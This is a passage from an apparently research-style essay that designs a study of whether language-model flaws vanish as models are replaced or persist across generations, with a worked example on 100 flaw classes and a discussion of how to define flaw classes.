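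The study should give every generation of models the same prompts, tools and amount of reasoning. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, only 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning models report whether reasoning was on, which makes results from the rest hard to compare with later ones. But a prompt written for one model can put its successor at a disadvantage, as the results for GPT-5 mini suggest. The study should therefore include a second setting in which testers may adapt the prompt to each model, within a fixed budget. If a failure disappears in the second setting, customers may need a better prompt more than a better model.

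The testers should also repeat some items on different days. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual check in which a database function generated with Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected a silent change in the service, but random variation could also explain a single failure.

*Targeted repairs.* Developers would need to tell the researchers which flaws they worked on. Some of those flaws would have disappeared anyway, so subtracting all the repaired flaws from the total that disappeared would underestimate the effect of turnover. For harmless flaws, such as a verbal habit, developers could choose half at random and leave them unrepaired for three model generations. Comparing the two halves would show what deliberate repair added and how much sooner it worked. Nobody should do this with a flaw that endangers people, so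 the study would provide less evidence about the flaws that matter most.

Each year, the researchers should add newly reported classes of flaw and test the older models for them too. This would show whether a flaw is new or had gone unnoticed. The researchers would need access to the old models, which is easy when the developer has published the parameters but often impossible when a company has withdrawn the model.

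*Matched changes.* Commercial releases differ in too many ways to show why a flaw disappeared. The researchers should also train small models with every combination of old or new architecture and old or new data. The comparison in which a transformer and a Mamba model failed on the same obscure facts covered part of this design. Each combination needs several training runs, because slight changes in training can produce negative flips (new errors on cases the earlier model got right) even when nothing important has changed.

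The two views make different predictions for each part of the study.

| Part of the study | Turnover view | Persistence view |
|---|---|---|
| New private items for the listed classes | Most classes fall below the agreed failure rate within a few generations | Models pass the old published items but many classes stay above the agreed rate |
| Fixed settings | Failures disappear without any change to the prompt | Many failures disappear only when testers adapt the prompt, or not at all |
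| Flaws that developers leave alone | Most disappear before a repair would have been ready | Most remain, while many of the repaired ones disappear |
| Flaws discovered later | They disappear about as fast as earlier ones did | They often have the same causes as older flaws, and they accumulate |
| Matched changes | A new architecture or new data removes many flaws, whatever their suspected causes | A change removes only the flaws whose cause it affects |
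| Relapse | Rare | Common wherever the cause remains |

Researchers could begin now with models whose developers have published the parameters, as Yu and colleagues did when they compared five generations of Qwen. To avoid hindsight, they would have to take their classes of flaws from papers and complaints that appeared before the second generation. The results for small open models might not apply to the largest commercial ones, but they would give a first estimate of p, the chance that a replacement removes a flaw.

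### A worked example with 100 classes

Suppose the study begins with 100 classes of flaw, all present in the first model. The first replacement removes 40. The second removes 12 of the remaining 60, and the third removes 3 of the remaining 48, leaving 45. The last two columns show how many classes would remain under two simple explanations.

| Replacement | Removed | Share of remaining classes removed | Classes left | Left if every class had a 40% chance of removal | Left if 57 classes had a 70% chance and 43 had none |
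|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 of 100 | 40% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Second | 12 of 60 | 20% | 48 | 36 | 48 |
| Third | 3 of 48 | 6% | 45 | 22 | 45 |

After three replacements, 55 classes are gone, fewer than the 78 one might expect from the first replacement alone, because the removal rate keeps falling. A mixture of short-lived and lasting flaws would produce this pattern even if no individual flaw became harder to remove, because the lasting ones make up a larger share of what is left after each replacement, as in the earlier worked comparison.

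The figures don't prove that 43 flaws are permanent. A small chance of removing each of these flaws at every replacement would fit the figures almost as well, and three replacements are too few to tell the difference. The third replacement might also have changed less than the first two, perhaps because the developer built the new model on the same pretraining run as its predecessor.

The classes of flaws discovered later help to separate these explanations. Suppose the researchers had added 30 newly discovered classes just before the third replacement. If the replacement removed 12 of those 30 but only 3 of the 48 old ones, it was still good at removing flaws, and the old ones were unusually hard to remove. If it removed only 2 of the 30, it probably changed little that affects such flaws. Newly discovered flaws may differ from the original ones in other ways, so this comparison would be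 informative but not conclusive.

Chance is a less likely explanation. If the removal rate had stayed at 20%, the probability that the third replacement would remove three or fewer of 48 classes would be less than 1%. That calculation assumes the classes disappear independently, but one change, such as adding step-by-step reasoning, might remove dozens at once. The study would therefore provide less information than 100 independent classes would, and it would need to include models from more than one developer.

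If 45 of the 100 classes of flaw survived three replacements, both sides could claim to have been right. More than half would have disappeared, as the turnover view predicts, but nearly half would remain. Developers might also have deliberately repaired some of the flaws that disappeared. If they had worked on 35 of those 55 classes, turnover alone might account for as few as 20 disappearances. Each side would therefore need to say beforehand how many unrepaired classes it expected to survive, and for how long.

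Classes that return complicate the count further. If 5 of the 55 classes returned after a fourth replacement, at least 55 would have disappeared at some point, but 5 of those would be back. Customers care about how many are still absent. A class whose failure rate is close to the limit could also seem to disappear and return by chance. To limit this, a study could count a class as removed when its measured failure rate falls below 1%, but as returned only when the rate rises above 3%. With 300 items, a class that really fails 1% of the time would exceed 3% in only about one test in a thousand.

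### Where one class ends and another begins

The example assumes that everyone agrees on how to define the 100 classes, but successive models can fail the same test for different reasons. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) followed AI agents through long security tasks and recorded the stage at which they failed. Gemini 2.5 mostly failed before it had observed the state of the system it was working on. Gemini 3.7 usually got that far but often failed later. The flaw persisted if it is defined as "fails to complete long security tasks", but if it is defined by what stopped the agent, one flaw was largely replaced by another.

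The narrower definition is more useful for repair, because a model that can already observe the system would gain little from help with observing it. A customer who needs the task done may reasonably prefer the broader definition, so the study should record both.

Sorting failures into classes is also partly a matter of judgement. Kostikova and colleagues grouped their papers with two methods, one that put each paper in a single group and another that allowed several. The methods agreed on several of the largest subjects, including reasoning, hallucination and security, which suggests that these are fairly natural categories. But the researchers disagreed with one another even on the simpler question of how far a paper discussed limitations. Their agreement was 0.27 at first, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.57 after they discussed their disagreements and refined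 the instructions. The proposed study would need at least two people to sort its failures independently, without knowing which model had produced them.

How broadly the researchers define each class of flaw can decide the result. Suppose they merge the 100 narrow classes into 20 broad ones, five to each, and count a broad class as removed only when all five are gone. If each narrow class has an independent 55% chance of disappearing, the chance that all five disappear is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. The same data would then show about 55 of the 100 narrow classes removed but only about one of the 20 broad ones. The real difference would probably be smaller, because flaws in the same broad class often share a cause and so tend to disappear together. But it could still be large enough to reverse the conclusion, so the researchers should publish the removal rate for both the narrow and the broad classes.
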